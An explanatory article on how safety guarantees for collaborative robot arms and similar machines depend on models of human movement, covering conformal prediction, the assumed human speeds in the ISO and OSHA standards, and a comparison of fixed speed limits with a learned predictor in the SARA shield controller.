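# Validating safety guarantees that depend on predicting what nearby people will do

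## How a safety guarantee comes to depend on a model of people

A robot arm and a worker share a bench. The arm carries parts from one tray to another while the worker drives screws half a metre away, close enough for a hand to enter the arm's path in well under a second. The arm keeps moving because its controller predicts that the worker will not reach across before the arm could stop. Usually the prediction is right and the line loses no time. But if the worker lunges for a dropped screw, the arm may still be moving when the worker's hand enters its path.

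Controllers of this kind repeat a safety check many times a second. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) builds on a controller that plans one further step of motion followed by a complete stop. The controller then computes a reachable set for the robot and another for the person, meaning all the positions each could occupy before the robot stops. The arm takes the step only if the two sets do not overlap. Otherwise it falls back on the last plan that passed the check, which ends in a safe stop.

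Engineers can compute the robot's reachable set tightly because they know its motors and its planned path. To compute the person's reachable set, they need a human model, which is a description of what people will do. It can be a fixed number or a trained network. A driverless car needs a model of pedestrians, and some schemes for overseeing AI need a model of the errors a human judge will make.

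### Guarantee, assumption, evidence

Before such a machine goes into service, somebody has to argue that it is safe enough, usually in a safety case. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe a safety case as a body of evidence joined to a clear, defensible argument for a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context. Regulators in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require safety cases. Many engineers draw them in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard diagram language with separate boxes for claims, for assumptions and for the evidence at the end of each branch. The boxes are separate because the argument holds only where its stated assumptions and context hold.

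The guarantee is that the arm will stop before the hand can touch it. The assumption about people might be that no hand moves faster than a certain speed, or that the hand stays inside a region that a neural network predicts. Evidence for that assumption can include measurements of people reaching, recordings from the factory, and trials with the robot running. A mathematical proof links the assumption to the guarantee, but the proof can be valid even if the assumption is false.

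Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, design a planner that keeps a robot away from each pedestrian's predicted position by the required distance plus a margin for prediction error. If the pedestrian stays within that margin of the prediction, the true distance is still large enough, so a bound on the chance of an error larger than the margin is also a bound on the chance of coming too close. Their safety theorem also needs Assumption 1, that the robot's actions do not change how the pedestrians behave. They write that this holds approximately in many applications, such as when a car drives conservatively. The proof cannot establish this assumption, because it is a claim about how pedestrians behave.

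Experiments can leave an assumption untested too. Thumm and colleagues compare their system with one that assumes a maximum speed for every part of the body. Before scoring either system, they remove every recording in which someone exceeded that maximum from the test data. This comparison is fair on the standard's own terms, but its results can't be used to estimate how often people exceed the limit.

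### Fixed limits and learned models

Human models come in two families. A fixed worst-case limit bounds what any person can do, such as the 2.0 metres per second in any direction that Thumm and colleagues take from a machine-safety standard. If a robot arm needs half a second to stop, a hand moving within that limit could end up anywhere within a metre of its current position. A predictor is a model learned from data that forecasts where the hand will be from how the worker is moving. The region around its forecast can be much smaller. Thumm and colleagues report regions with a median volume 7.6 times smaller than those from the fixed limit.

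The two families fail in different ways. A fixed limit that is too high makes the robot stop for people who were never going to touch it, which reduces the factory's output every day. If the limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds whenever somebody exceeds it, and there is no estimate of how likely that is. A fixed limit is at least easy to dispute, since anyone with a motion-capture system can measure whether people stay within it.

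A predictor restores the factory's lost output, but its mistakes are harder to see. A wrong prediction puts a small region in the wrong place, and the controller may be unable to distinguish that region from a correct one. Thumm and colleagues warn that learned methods "can catastrophically fail" on inputs unlike those they trained on. A certifier cannot check a network by comparing one of its numbers with a physical measurement, but can measure how often the person ends up inside the predicted region. This proportion is called the coverage, and conformal prediction is the most common way to promise a level of coverage in advance.

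### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The guarantee depends on exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a list of random quantities as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, even though each card dealt changes the odds for the next. The arm's encounters with workers are not exchangeable if an analyst, given the recorded encounters and tomorrow's in shuffled order without dates, could pick out tomorrow's more often than by chance.

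Split conformal prediction, the version in widest use, turns this condition into a radius around a forecast:

1. Divide the recorded encounters in two. Train the predictor on one part and keep the other part, the calibration data, out of training.
2. Run the finished predictor on each calibration encounter and measure its error, for instance the distance between where it placed the hand half a second ahead and where the hand went.
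3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. Call their number n.
4. Choose a permitted miss rate, a. Work out (n + 1) × (1 − a), round up to a whole number k, and take the k-th smallest error as the radius.
5. In each new encounter, draw a sphere of that radius around the predicted position and treat all of it as space the hand might occupy.

With 99 calibration encounters and a permitted miss rate of 5%, the radius is the 95th smallest error, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. If that error was 12 centimetres, the controller keeps the arm at least 12 centimetres from every forecast position.

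This works because the new encounter's error is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100 among the new and 99 old errors, provided the hundred encounters are exchangeable and no two errors tie. The new error falls within the radius exactly when its rank is 95 or lower, so it has a 95% chance of doing so.

Once the predictor is fixed, the coverage guarantee depends on exchangeability and not on the model being correct, as *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes in a review of the method. A poor predictor makes large errors on the calibration data and so gets a large radius. The arm then hardly moves, but the promised coverage still holds. This is attractive for certification because nobody has to verify the internals of a neural network. Certification instead relies on the claim that the people in the recordings and the people at the bench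 are, statistically, one population behaving in one way.

### How many encounters a small miss rate needs

The rule in step 4 fails if k is larger than n, since there is no hundredth smallest among 99 errors. A finite radius therefore needs (n + 1)(1 − a) ≤ n, which simplifies to n ≥ 1/a − 1. A miss rate of 5% needs at least 19 encounters, one in a thousand needs 999, and one in a million needs 999,999.

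Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) point out in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* that below that number the radius becomes infinite by convention, which gives full coverage but no information. The hand could then be anywhere, so the arm would never start. Just above that number, the radius is finite but unstable, because it depends on the one or two largest errors that happened to occur during recording.

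The number of recorded walks needed can rise quickly when the guarantee covers more than one instant. Lindemann and colleagues set margins meant to contain a pedestrian at every step of a walk by dividing the permitted miss rate equally among the steps. With 20 steps and a 5% overall miss rate, each step may miss only 0.25% of the time, and the minimum rises from 19 recorded walks to 399. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) instead score each walk by its single worst error. This keeps the minimum at 19, but the same radius must apply throughout the walk.

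A camera running at 25 frames a second records a million frames in about eleven hours, but these provide far fewer than a million independent samples because neighbouring frames show nearly the same movement. Thumm and colleagues feed their predictor windows of 50 frames, and consecutive windows share 49 of them, so they count far fewer independent samples than windows when they estimate how often predictions fail. A safety case that cites a million calibration examples should include the number of separate encounters and people they come from.

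Pasche and colleagues propose getting past this limit by fitting a standard statistical curve for extreme values to the largest calibration errors, then using it to estimate a radius larger than any error in the data. In simulations and in forecasts of river flow, this gave finite and more reliable intervals where the ordinary method failed. However, it requires a further assumption about the shape of the tail, and it is doubtful that errors in predicting people fit that assumption. The largest errors may occur when someone falls or is shoved, and we can learn little about those movements from a thousand ordinary reaches.

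### An average over encounters

A coverage of 95% is an average, so the predictions can still fail every time for some group of people. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the extreme case. The predicted sets always contain the truth for group A, which is 90% of people, and never for group B, which is the other 10%. Overall coverage is still the promised 90%. In a factory, group B could be the few workers who reach with the left hand, or a situation, such as clearing a jam, in which everybody moves oddly.

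One remedy is to calibrate each group separately, with its own sorted list of errors and its own radius. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee then holds within every group. But the sample limit also applies within every group, so with five kinds of worker and a miss rate of one in a thousand, calibration needs at least 999 encounters with each kind. The controller also has to know which group it is dealing with. Dividing the groups further can't extend the guarantee to every exact situation. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when situations vary continuously, no method can do this without further assumptions, unless it gives uselessly large sets.

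*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) states that the guarantee holds on average over the random selection of both the test cases and the calibration data, but a manufacturer calibrates once and ships the resulting radius. For independent encounters, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of the coverage that a single calibration set produces. In the example of 99 encounters, their formula gives about a 44% chance that the real coverage is below 95%. Using the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th cuts that chance to about 4% but makes the sphere larger. More data also helps. With 1,000 calibration points and a 90% target, Angelopoulos and Bates find that coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) extends the calculation to finite batches of future cases and derives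 from it a rule for choosing the size of the calibration set. A certifier would do well to ask for a guarantee about the coverage of the installed radius, which is stricter than a guarantee about the average over calibration sets.

### Four ways the data stop matching the people

All these calculations assume exchangeability, which Thumm and colleagues say is unlikely to hold for their own system in unseen situations. A distribution shift is a difference between the behaviour in the data and the behaviour that occurs in use. Distribution shifts in human behaviour have at least four everyday sources.

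Recorded behavior can stop matching what people do near the system, most simply because the people are new. A plant might record its experienced day shift and then take on trainees, who hesitate and reach back for things they forgot. The place can also be new. A pedestrian predictor calibrated in a town where people wait for the green light will mispredict pedestrians in a city where they cross whenever there is a gap. The same people in the same place can also change their habits, as when walkers who used to glance at the traffic start looking at their phones. In all three cases, new recordings can restore the match, provided that somebody notices the change and the system falls back to something safe in the meantime. Statisticians can sometimes reweight the old data instead, if they know how the new mix of cases differs from the old.

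The fourth source is people reacting to the machine. Pedestrians who cross calmly in front of a slow car behave differently when the car accelerates, so, as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note, recordings made with the slow car are not exchangeable with encounters with the fast one. This is policy-induced shift, a distribution shift caused by the system's own actions. A better predictor can cause it, since smaller predicted sets let the car drive faster and closer to people than it did when the calibration data was collected.

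## The walking speed built into the standards for collaborative robots

A safety guarantee that assumes a fixed maximum human speed needs no calibration data. It still holds when workers or their habits change, as long as nobody exceeds that speed. For people on foot around industrial machines, the usual assumption is 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. Engineers use this figure to calculate how far a robot must stay from a worker to be able to stop in time.

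The rules for robots that share space with workers are part of ISO 10218, the International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) safety standard for industrial robots. ISO first published them separately in 2016, as the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. A revision that took nearly eight years added them to ISO 10218, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 1 covers the robot as its manufacturer designs it. Part 2, ISO 10218-2:2025, covers the finished installation, including the gripper, sensors and cell layout. Part 2 excludes hazards that arise where the public has access (ISO, 2025), so the people it protects are workers.

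Bricher and Müller (2025), who tested neural networks for locating workers near a robot, list four ways of working under the specification. The robot can hold still while a worker is in its space, or a worker can guide it by hand. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops so that it is still before a person can reach it. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but it moves gently enough to keep the contact below pain or injury limits. Speed and separation monitoring depends most on a model of how people move.

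### How far away the robot must stay

The distance that the robot has to keep is the protective separation distance. In ISO/TS 15066 it is the sum of six terms:

S = human travel + robot travel while reacting + robot stopping distance + reach-in distance + uncertainty in the person's position + uncertainty in the robot's position

Human travel is the distance a person could cover between when the sensor detects them and when the robot stops. The reach-in distance allows for how far a hand can get into the sensor's field before it detects the hand.

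Suppose an arm moving towards a worker at 1 m/s takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly for 0.4 seconds. The reach-in distance is 0.2 m, and the two position uncertainties add up to 0.1 m.

| Term | Calculation | Person walking at 1.6 m/s | Person running at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human travel | speed × 0.5 s | 0.8 m | 1.5 m |
| Robot travel while reacting | 1 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.1 m | 0.1 m |
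| Robot stopping distance | ½ × 1 m/s × 0.4 s | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| Reach-in distance | given | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| Both position uncertainties | given | 0.1 m | 0.1 m |
| Separation distance | sum | 1.4 m | 2.1 m |

If the cell keeps a separation of 1.4 m and somebody runs at 3 m/s, the robot starts braking on time but doesn't stop before the runner reaches it. In the worst case, where the reach-in and uncertainty allowances are both used up, the runner reaches the arm after about 0.29 seconds, while it is still moving at 0.54 m/s. If the sensor detects the runner at once and in exactly the right place, the runner reaches the arm after 0.37 seconds, when it is moving at 0.32 m/s. With the same detection, 1.4 m would be enough for somebody moving at 2.2 m/s. A designer can't count on detection this good, because the allowances exist to cover the sensor's errors.

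Bricher and Müller explain that when no sensor measures how fast a person is moving, the specification uses a constant speed: 1.6 m/s if the person is more than half a metre away, and 2.0 m/s if they are closer. A cell that can measure the person's speed can use the measured value instead. For a worker walking at 0.8 m/s, this reduces the distance in the example from 1.4 m to 1.0 m. But the designer has then replaced the fixed limit with a prediction that the worker will not speed up in the next half second.

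Engineers began testing this equation as soon as ISO published it. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, analysed and tested it for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They stressed that the monitoring function comes from external observer systems that have to be added to the robot cell, and they still saw a need for technical advances on the way to a standard.

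Later trials have been cautious with human participants. Podgorelec, Uran and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot*, monitored an industrial arm with a laser scanner originally built for railways. They used a dummy in the first experiment, and in early experiments with a person they put a table between the person and the arm. After checking video of the trials by eye, they concluded that the system was safe within "reasonably limited ranges" of robot and human speeds. Trials like this can show that the sensor and brakes work, but not how fast an unprepared worker might approach.

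### What supports 1.6 and 2.0 metres per second

Both speeds also appear in ISO 13855, a more general standard on where to place light curtains, pressure mats and other safeguards around machines. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety-equipment company Pilz, explains how the 2024 edition combines them. The designer first multiplies the stopping time by 2.0 m/s, the speed for arms and hands. If the distance is more than half a metre, the designer may recalculate it with the walking speed of 1.6 m/s, but the distance must still be at least half a metre.

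Without the supplements for reach and measurement error, a machine that stops in 0.3 seconds needs a distance of 0.6 m at the hand speed of 2.0 m/s and 0.48 m at the walking speed of 1.6 m/s, so the rule allows the safeguard to be half a metre from the danger. A hand that kept moving at 2.0 m/s would cover that half metre in 0.25 seconds, before the machine had stopped. Without the supplements, then, the rule protects the worker only if hands slow down over longer distances.

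ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) describes the approach speeds in ISO 13855 as "time tested and proven in practical experience". The English phrase is ambiguous, and the translations differ. The German note describes values with a long record of working in practice, while the French note describes values that somebody timed and then verified in practical trials. These would be different kinds of evidence. Timing people shows what share of them stay below 1.6 m/s. A long record with few accidents supports the whole arrangement, which includes the supplements, the cautious stopping times and people's tendency not to hurry towards a running machine. It is weaker evidence for the speed alone, and weaker still for a bench where a worker comes within reach of the arm hundreds of times a shift.

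ISO also excludes running, jumping and falling from the standard and notes that other kinds of approach can be faster. The 1.6 m/s figure is therefore based on people walking near the machine, and many workers could move faster if they wanted to. Employers can forbid running, but rules won't prevent falls. ISO (2024) requires designers to confirm that their application is within the standard's assumptions, so a designer who expects people to run past the robot, say to catch a shift bus, cannot simply use 1.6 m/s.

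The standard applies to people aged 14 and over. The first international edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2002), applied adult speeds to children too, pending specific data. A later text, which SAI Global's *AS 4024.2801* (2017) reproduces for Australia, left it to designers to allow for children.

The walking speed is hard to trace to a particular measurement. SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025), an interview with a standards manager at a sensor company, traces ISO 13855 to the 1998 European standard EN 999. The 2002 edition of ISO 13855 derived its distances from data on population groups likely to be found in Europe and included an annex on walking speeds and stride lengths. The text in the Australian standard is more exact about the reach-in distance, for which the committee used body measurements from the 5th to the 95th percentile, but for the data in general that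 text cites only experience of industrial application.

BSI's proposal for another ISO standard, *Basic human locomotion speed for ergonomic design*, would define how to measure normal, steady walking speed. Committees would then have a common method, but safety distances depend on how fast people move when they hurry.

### Measurements of hand speed

The figure of 1.6 m/s has a clearer history in the United States, where it is a hand speed. *Evaluating the OSHA hand speed constant for stamping press applications* (Garnett, Davis and colleagues, 2018) traces it to experiments published in 1935, in which Löbl estimated the maximum hand speed of five men who started from a fixed hand position. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted the value for power presses, and *Revisiting the OSHA Hand Speed Constant* (Garnett, 2017) reports that American standards bodies later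 applied it to robots. Its match with ISO's walking speed may be a coincidence.

On many presses, the operator starts the stroke by pushing two buttons at once, which keeps both hands out of the way. But the operator may then let go, notice that the part is crooked and reach in to straighten it before the press closes. In OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool*, the minimum distance from the buttons to the die is therefore a hand speed of 63 inches per second (1.6 m/s) multiplied by the time the press takes to close. If the press closes in a quarter of a second, the buttons must be at least 0.4 m away.

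Jensen and Stobbe (2016), in *Safe Distance for Machinery Actuators*, cite an earlier review that found serious weaknesses in the experiments behind this number, including small samples and unrealistic simulations of press work. They single out a better study from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, in which 60 machine operators worked a simulated press. At random moments the press knocked the part out of place, and the operators reached in quickly to correct it. The researchers concluded that the formula does not always protect the 40% of operators who can reach faster than 1.6 m/s.

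Jensen and Stobbe then ran the same test on nine male engineering students, with the buttons in many different positions. The average speed of a reach rose with its length. They judged from the video that the hand spends more of a long reach near its top speed. ISO's rule, by contrast, lets designers assume a lower speed when the distance is more than half a metre. The two are not directly comparable, since the students were reaching from one spot and ISO's lower figure is for walking, but the result does not support the idea that a hand slows down within arm's length.

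Garnett and colleagues tested 60 college students. With the buttons in a low position, 95% of them reached at 1.51 m/s or less, so the American constant was adequate. With the buttons higher up, the 95th-percentile speed was 2.83 m/s, and the constant protected fewer than 10% of the students. At that speed, a hand crosses the 0.4 m in the example in 0.14 seconds, well before the press has closed. Jensen and Stobbe's students had been faster from the low buttons, so the results conflict on which position is more dangerous, but both experiments show that one constant does not fit both positions.

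ISO's higher hand speed of 2.0 m/s doesn't cover these results either. Among the 60 machine operators, the twelve men in their twenties averaged 2.18 m/s from the upper buttons and 2.09 m/s from the lower ones. Garnett estimates that protecting 95% of people aged 20 to 30 would take a constant of 3.5 to 3.9 m/s if their hands could start anywhere, which is closer to the situation at a robot bench. In some of these experiments the researchers asked people to reach quickly and kept only the fastest of four attempts, so the figures describe how fast people can move in a hurry. None of these studies measured how often a worker beside a robot moves like that.

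### Machines that move towards people

Much of ISO 13855 concerns a person approaching a stationary machine. The 2024 edition added a dynamic separation distance for hazards that move, such as a robot arm or a driverless truck, with separate calculations for known and unknown directions of approach. It kept the human speeds at 1.6 and 2.0 m/s.

For an unknown direction, Pilz gives the distance as the usual sum plus a term M for the machine's own movement:

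M = v × T − (d/2) × t² + (a/2) × r²

Here v is the machine's speed when the person is detected and T is the total time until it is safe. The second term subtracts the distance saved by braking at d for time t. The third adds the distance gained if the machine is still accelerating at a during the control system's response time r. The arm in the earlier example has v = 1 m/s, T = 0.5 s, d = 2.5 m/s² and t = 0.4 s. If it is not accelerating, M is 0.3 m, the sum of its reaction and stopping distances.

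This calculation needs no forecast of where the person is going. If the direction is known, a designer may be able to account for somebody walking across the robot's path or away from it, but the safety case then has to explain how the direction is known. An inspector can see a railing that leaves only one way in, but a camera that infers direction from a person's last few steps is a predictor, and its errors need the same scrutiny as any other predictor's. The trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation says that dynamic distances are more accurate but give users of the standard more responsibility.

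### Permitting contact but limiting its force

Power and force limiting avoids most of this prediction, because the robot can still be moving when the person reaches it, as long as it is slow enough that a collision stays below a limit for the body part it hits. A rough calculation converts a force limit into a speed limit. Treat the body part as a spring of stiffness k that cannot move away, and the arm as a mass m that hits it at speed v. At the peak of the impact, the spring has absorbed all the arm's energy, so F²/2k = mv²/2 and the peak force is F = v√(mk). With illustrative values of 10 kg and 40,000 newtons per metre, an arm moving at 1 m/s produces a peak force of 632 newtons. Staying below 150 newtons would mean slowing to 0.24 m/s.

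The specification also limits pressure, since the same force does more damage through a sharp corner than through a flat plate. *The future of robotic disassembly*, a review of robots that take products apart, describes the limits as the greatest force and pressure that people can tolerate in an accidental contact. The limits are therefore also a model of people. Some people feel pain or bruise sooner than others, so any single limit protects only part of the population. The limit also has to be for the right body part, because a blow that is harmless to the thigh could injure the face. The v in the calculation is the speed at which the robot arm and the body part meet, so a worker who swings a hand into a slow-moving arm adds the hand's speed to the impact.

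Chemweno, Pintelon and Decre reviewed the research on ISO/TS 15066 in *Orienting safety assurance with outcomes of hazard analysis and risk assessment*. The specification tells designers to base their safeguards on a hazard analysis, but they found that published studies often leave it unclear how to get from one to the other, which makes it hard to verify that a safeguard is sufficient. For force limits, the difficult part is verifying that the arm can hit only certain body parts. If a cell's speed is based on contact with the forearm, designers need to have considered whether the arm could hit a worker's head when the worker bends down to pick up a screw.

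Low speed also reduces output. Bricher and Müller note that plants often run the robot everywhere at the lowest speed permitted at any point in its workspace. Many heavy industrial robots have no force-limiting sensors, so they cannot use this method on its own. Bricher and Müller's system combines both approaches. The arm moves fast while people are far away and, when someone comes near, slows to a speed that is safe for contact with the body part it might hit. In a screwdriving task, this cut the cycle time by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. However, the system relies on a neural network to distinguish a hand from a head, and if the network gets this wrong, the arm may move too fast for the part it hits. They describe the system as a feasibility study, not as one that a factory could certify.

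### What a stopwatch and a tape measure can check

The best argument for fixed numbers is that an inspector can check most of the calculation without any data on workers. Pilz explains that the designer of a new machine can measure its stopping time ten times and use the longest result. The inspector can then measure the distance to the safeguard with a tape. Under COVR's test protocol *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021), the tester records the gap that remains after a robot that monitors separation comes to a full stop. Bricher and Müller used a simple method to time a camera system. They had the robot controller flash a light bulb and measured how long the arm took to slow down after the camera saw it. They repeated this for five minutes with each neural network and kept the longest delay.

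These checks are statistical as well. If eleven stops are exchangeable and no two take the same time, the eleventh has a 1 in 11 chance of taking longer than any of the first ten, by the ranking argument behind conformal prediction. ISO notes that the stopping time typically includes a tolerance for uncertainty, and the safety of the distance depends partly on that tolerance. But anyone who doubts the result can time another hundred stops in an afternoon.

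Responsibility is also easier to assign with fixed walking speeds than with a learned predictor. An ISO committee chose the speeds, the sensor's manufacturer states its response time, and the company that installs the robot measures the stopping time and sets the distance. After an accident, an investigator can repeat each measurement and find which was wrong. With a learned predictor, the fault might lie in the recordings, the training or the calibration, which different companies may have done. The law may also require a third party to assess the system before it goes on sale.

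This defence is much stronger for the robot's half of the calculation than for the human half. The arm's stopping time is measured with a stopwatch on the factory floor, but the inspector accepts the 1.6 m/s without measuring it. When researchers timed hands at presses, many were faster than the 63 inches per second in OSHA's formula for presses, and recorded movements beside robots have also exceeded 1.6 m/s. OSHA still uses its figure, which Löbl estimated from five men in 1935.

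## A robot arm that stops in time under two models of the worker

The controller in the opening example, which plans one step of motion followed by a complete stop, is SARA shield, a safety layer for robot arms. It sits between the program that decides where the arm should go and the motors, and it blocks any movement it cannot verify. Its developers have run it with two models of the worker. One is the fixed limit, which assumes that no part of the worker's body moves faster than 1.6 metres per second. The other is a neural network that predicts where the worker's joints will be over the next 0.4 seconds. The robot's side of the safety argument hardly changes between the two, so comparing them shows what a certifier gains and loses when a predictor replaces a fixed limit.

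### Always holding a way to stop

SARA stands for Safe Autonomous human-robot collaboration through Reachability Analysis. Reachability analysis computes reachable sets from current positions and limits on movement. The exact set is usually impossible to compute, so the program computes a larger one that is certain to contain it. SARA shield encloses each part of the worker's body and each link of the arm in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, because a computer can quickly check whether two capsules overlap.

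Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, describe the original version, which repeats these steps every 4 milliseconds:

1. Plan the next short step towards the goal, then add a braking path that brings the arm from the end of that step to a complete stop.
2. Compute everywhere the arm could be along the step and the braking path, and everywhere the worker could be during the same time.
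3. If the two never overlap, take the step and store its braking path.
4. If they overlap, discard the plan and follow the braking path stored in the previous round.

The braking path keeps to the route of the planned movement, so the arm slows down without swerving.

The safety argument proves by induction that the arm always has a verified way to stop. It has one at the start because it is at rest. Suppose it has one at the beginning of some later round. If the new plan passes the check, the arm takes the step and ends it with a new verified braking path. If the plan fails, the arm follows the braking path it already has, which ends in a stop. Either way, it has a verified way to stop at the beginning of the next round, and so at the beginning of every round after that.

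The proof assumes one thing about the worker, that they stay inside the reachable set used for the check until the arm has stopped. A fixed speed limit makes this easy to maintain from one round to the next. If a hand has obeyed the limit so far, everywhere it can still go lies inside the old set, so a new measurement can only shrink the set. Learned predictions don't nest this way. A network may predict a reach to the left and, 40 milliseconds later, a reach to the right, so each round is a new chance to be wrong. If each prediction independently had a 99% chance of being right, the chance that a hundred in a row were right would be 37%. At 25 predictions a second, a hundred predictions take four seconds. The induction therefore gives lasting safety only if the model of the worker is almost never wrong in any single round.

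The proof also permits some contact. In Thumm and Althoff's simulations, a learning program chose the arm's movements, at first at random. Without the shield, the moving arm hit the simulated person in about 20% of episodes with random goals. With the shield it never did, although about 10% of episodes at the end of training ended with the person walking into the stationary arm. The simulated person replayed a single motion-capture recording of someone walking to a table and using a wrench, with small random shifts in position and starting time. This was a reasonable test of the software, but one recording doesn't capture how people's movements vary.

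### What the fixed version assumes about people

An arm that stops for every possible contact wastes time. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) therefore extends the shield to permit gentle contact. The arm may touch the worker if the moving link's energy is below the limit for the body part it could hit. The limit is lower if the arm could trap that body part. For a sharp edge against a hand, it is 0.375 joules if the hand is free to recoil and 0.02 joules if the arm could pin it against a table. The shield uses the reachable sets to rule out pinning, for instance when the gap between arm and table is wider than a hand.

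The proof for this version depends on assumptions about the equipment, all of which engineers can check by measurement. It assumes that the sensors locate the worker within a known error and delay, that the arm follows its planned path within a known error, and that the shield has a map of everything the arm could pin someone against. The shield enlarges the worker's reachable set to allow for the sensors' error and delay.

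It also depends on three assumptions about people: no body part approaches the robot faster than 1.6 m/s, nobody's limbs are thicker than the 95th percentile unless someone tells the system otherwise, and workers do not actively move into contact that would hurt them. The third assumption means that the impact speed never exceeds the arm's speed.

A worker can obey the speed limit and still exceed the contact limit by hitting an arm that is standing still. Thumm and colleagues quote an effective mass of 0.6 kg for a hand. A hand that swings into a stationary arm at 1.6 m/s has a kinetic energy of ½ × 0.6 × 1.6² = 0.77 joules, which is more than the 0.49 joules that the shield allows for a blow to the hand from a blunt part. So even the fixed human model includes an assumption about hurtful contact as well as a speed, and a safety case that mentions only the speed leaves out part of the model.

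Thumm and colleagues used a certified force sensor to measure how hard the arm strikes. They simulated five body parts, from the hand to the face, and fitted the arm with four shapes of tool. They took five measurements for each combination, and none of the hundred exceeded its limit. Then they had the arm strike pendulums of different weights and calculated the energy of each blow from how high the pendulum swung. These energies were also below the limits. In the force tests, the researchers entered the person's position by hand to match the sensor's location. The results therefore show that the arm slows down enough when the shield has the person's correct position, but not that people stay within the reachable set.

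The same researchers measured how much each safety method limited the arm's movement. They recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes each beside a stopped robot, then simulated the arm working alongside the recorded people. An arm that stopped whenever anyone came within 1.17 m of its base covered 6.8% of the distance it would have covered with no safety layer. Checking reachable sets and stopping at the last possible moment raised this to 59.2%, and permitting gentle contact raised it to 92.6%. All three methods are provably safe under the same assumptions about people.

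A plant can therefore recover most of the output it seems to lose under a fixed speed limit without any learned prediction. Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) report in *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* that real installations often use static zones or simply detect whether a person is present. This suggests that many factories are closer to the first method than to the others. A plant considering a predictor should compare it with the best method that uses the fixed limit.

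### Replacing the speed limit with a network

In 2026, Thumm and colleagues kept the shield's loop but changed how it computes the worker's reachable set. Two cameras film the worker at 25 frames a second. One network finds 13 joints in each image and estimates how uncertain each position is, and the program combines the two views into 3D positions. A second network uses the last 50 poses, or two seconds of movement, to predict the next ten, and estimates how uncertain each predicted joint position is.

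Conformal prediction turns these outputs into spheres. For each prediction in the calibration data, the researchers divide the error by the network's reported uncertainty. They use the 99th percentile of these ratios as a multiplier, calculated separately for each joint and time step. If the multiplier for the wrist at 0.4 seconds were 4, a reported uncertainty of 2 cm would give a sphere radius of 8 cm, and an uncertainty of 5 cm would give 20 cm. The spheres can therefore be small while the worker stands still and large during a fast reach, if the reported uncertainty rises when the error does.

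The spheres still grow at the speed limit of 1.6 m/s between predicted steps and after the last one. An arm that needs more than 0.4 seconds to stop depends on the old speed assumption beyond the first 0.4 seconds.

The multipliers apply only to situations like those in the calibration data, so the system also has a detector for unfamiliar inputs. It scores camera images and sequences of poses using the network's gradients, which measure how the output would change if the network's weights changed slightly. The researchers set the threshold so that 95% of calibration inputs pass. Each prediction uses 50 images, so rejecting every prediction based on a flagged image would reject 92.3% of predictions if images were flagged independently (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.923).

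The program fills a gap in the pose history with a pose from its previous prediction, and accepts a new prediction only if the last three poses came from real images. If the sequence of poses looks unfamiliar, the program keeps using the earlier prediction, which runs out after ten steps. On recorded data, this reduced the share of time without a usable pose history from 14.75% to 9.45%. The paper's introduction describes this as a 36% cut in interruptions "in real-world operation", but the measurement comes from the recordings. About one in seven motion predictions was still invalid.

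Reusing predictions makes them less accurate, and these figures only partly show by how much. The average error rose by 2.6%, but Thumm and colleagues do not report how the coverage changed. They also tested the detector only on recordings from the collection they used for training, which shows how often it interrupts ordinary movement but not how many strange inputs it catches. Measuring that would require testing it on inputs such as a worker in a hooded coat, or one carrying a box that hides both arms. The system treats a picture with nobody in it as unfamiliar, and the researchers defer handling people who enter or leave the workspace to future work. A certifier would need that work done first, since people walk into most robot cells many times a day.

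### A test on one actor

The recordings come from Human3.6M, a public motion-capture dataset of actors doing everyday activities such as walking, eating and talking on the phone. Thumm and colleagues trained on five of the actors, calibrated on a sixth and tested on a seventh. They compared their spheres with regions that grow at 1.6 m/s in every direction.

| | Fixed limit of 1.6 m/s | Learned predictor |
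|---|---|---|
| Joint positions inside the region | 97.93% | 98.25% |
| Coverage target | none | 99% |
| Average volume of a region | 0.191 m³ | 0.017 m³ |
| Radius of a sphere with that volume | 36 cm | 16 cm |

The learned regions are 11 times smaller by volume. The reduction in distance is smaller, because a sphere with an eleventh of the volume has a bit less than half the radius. Distance matters more than volume here because the arm has to stop before it reaches a hand.

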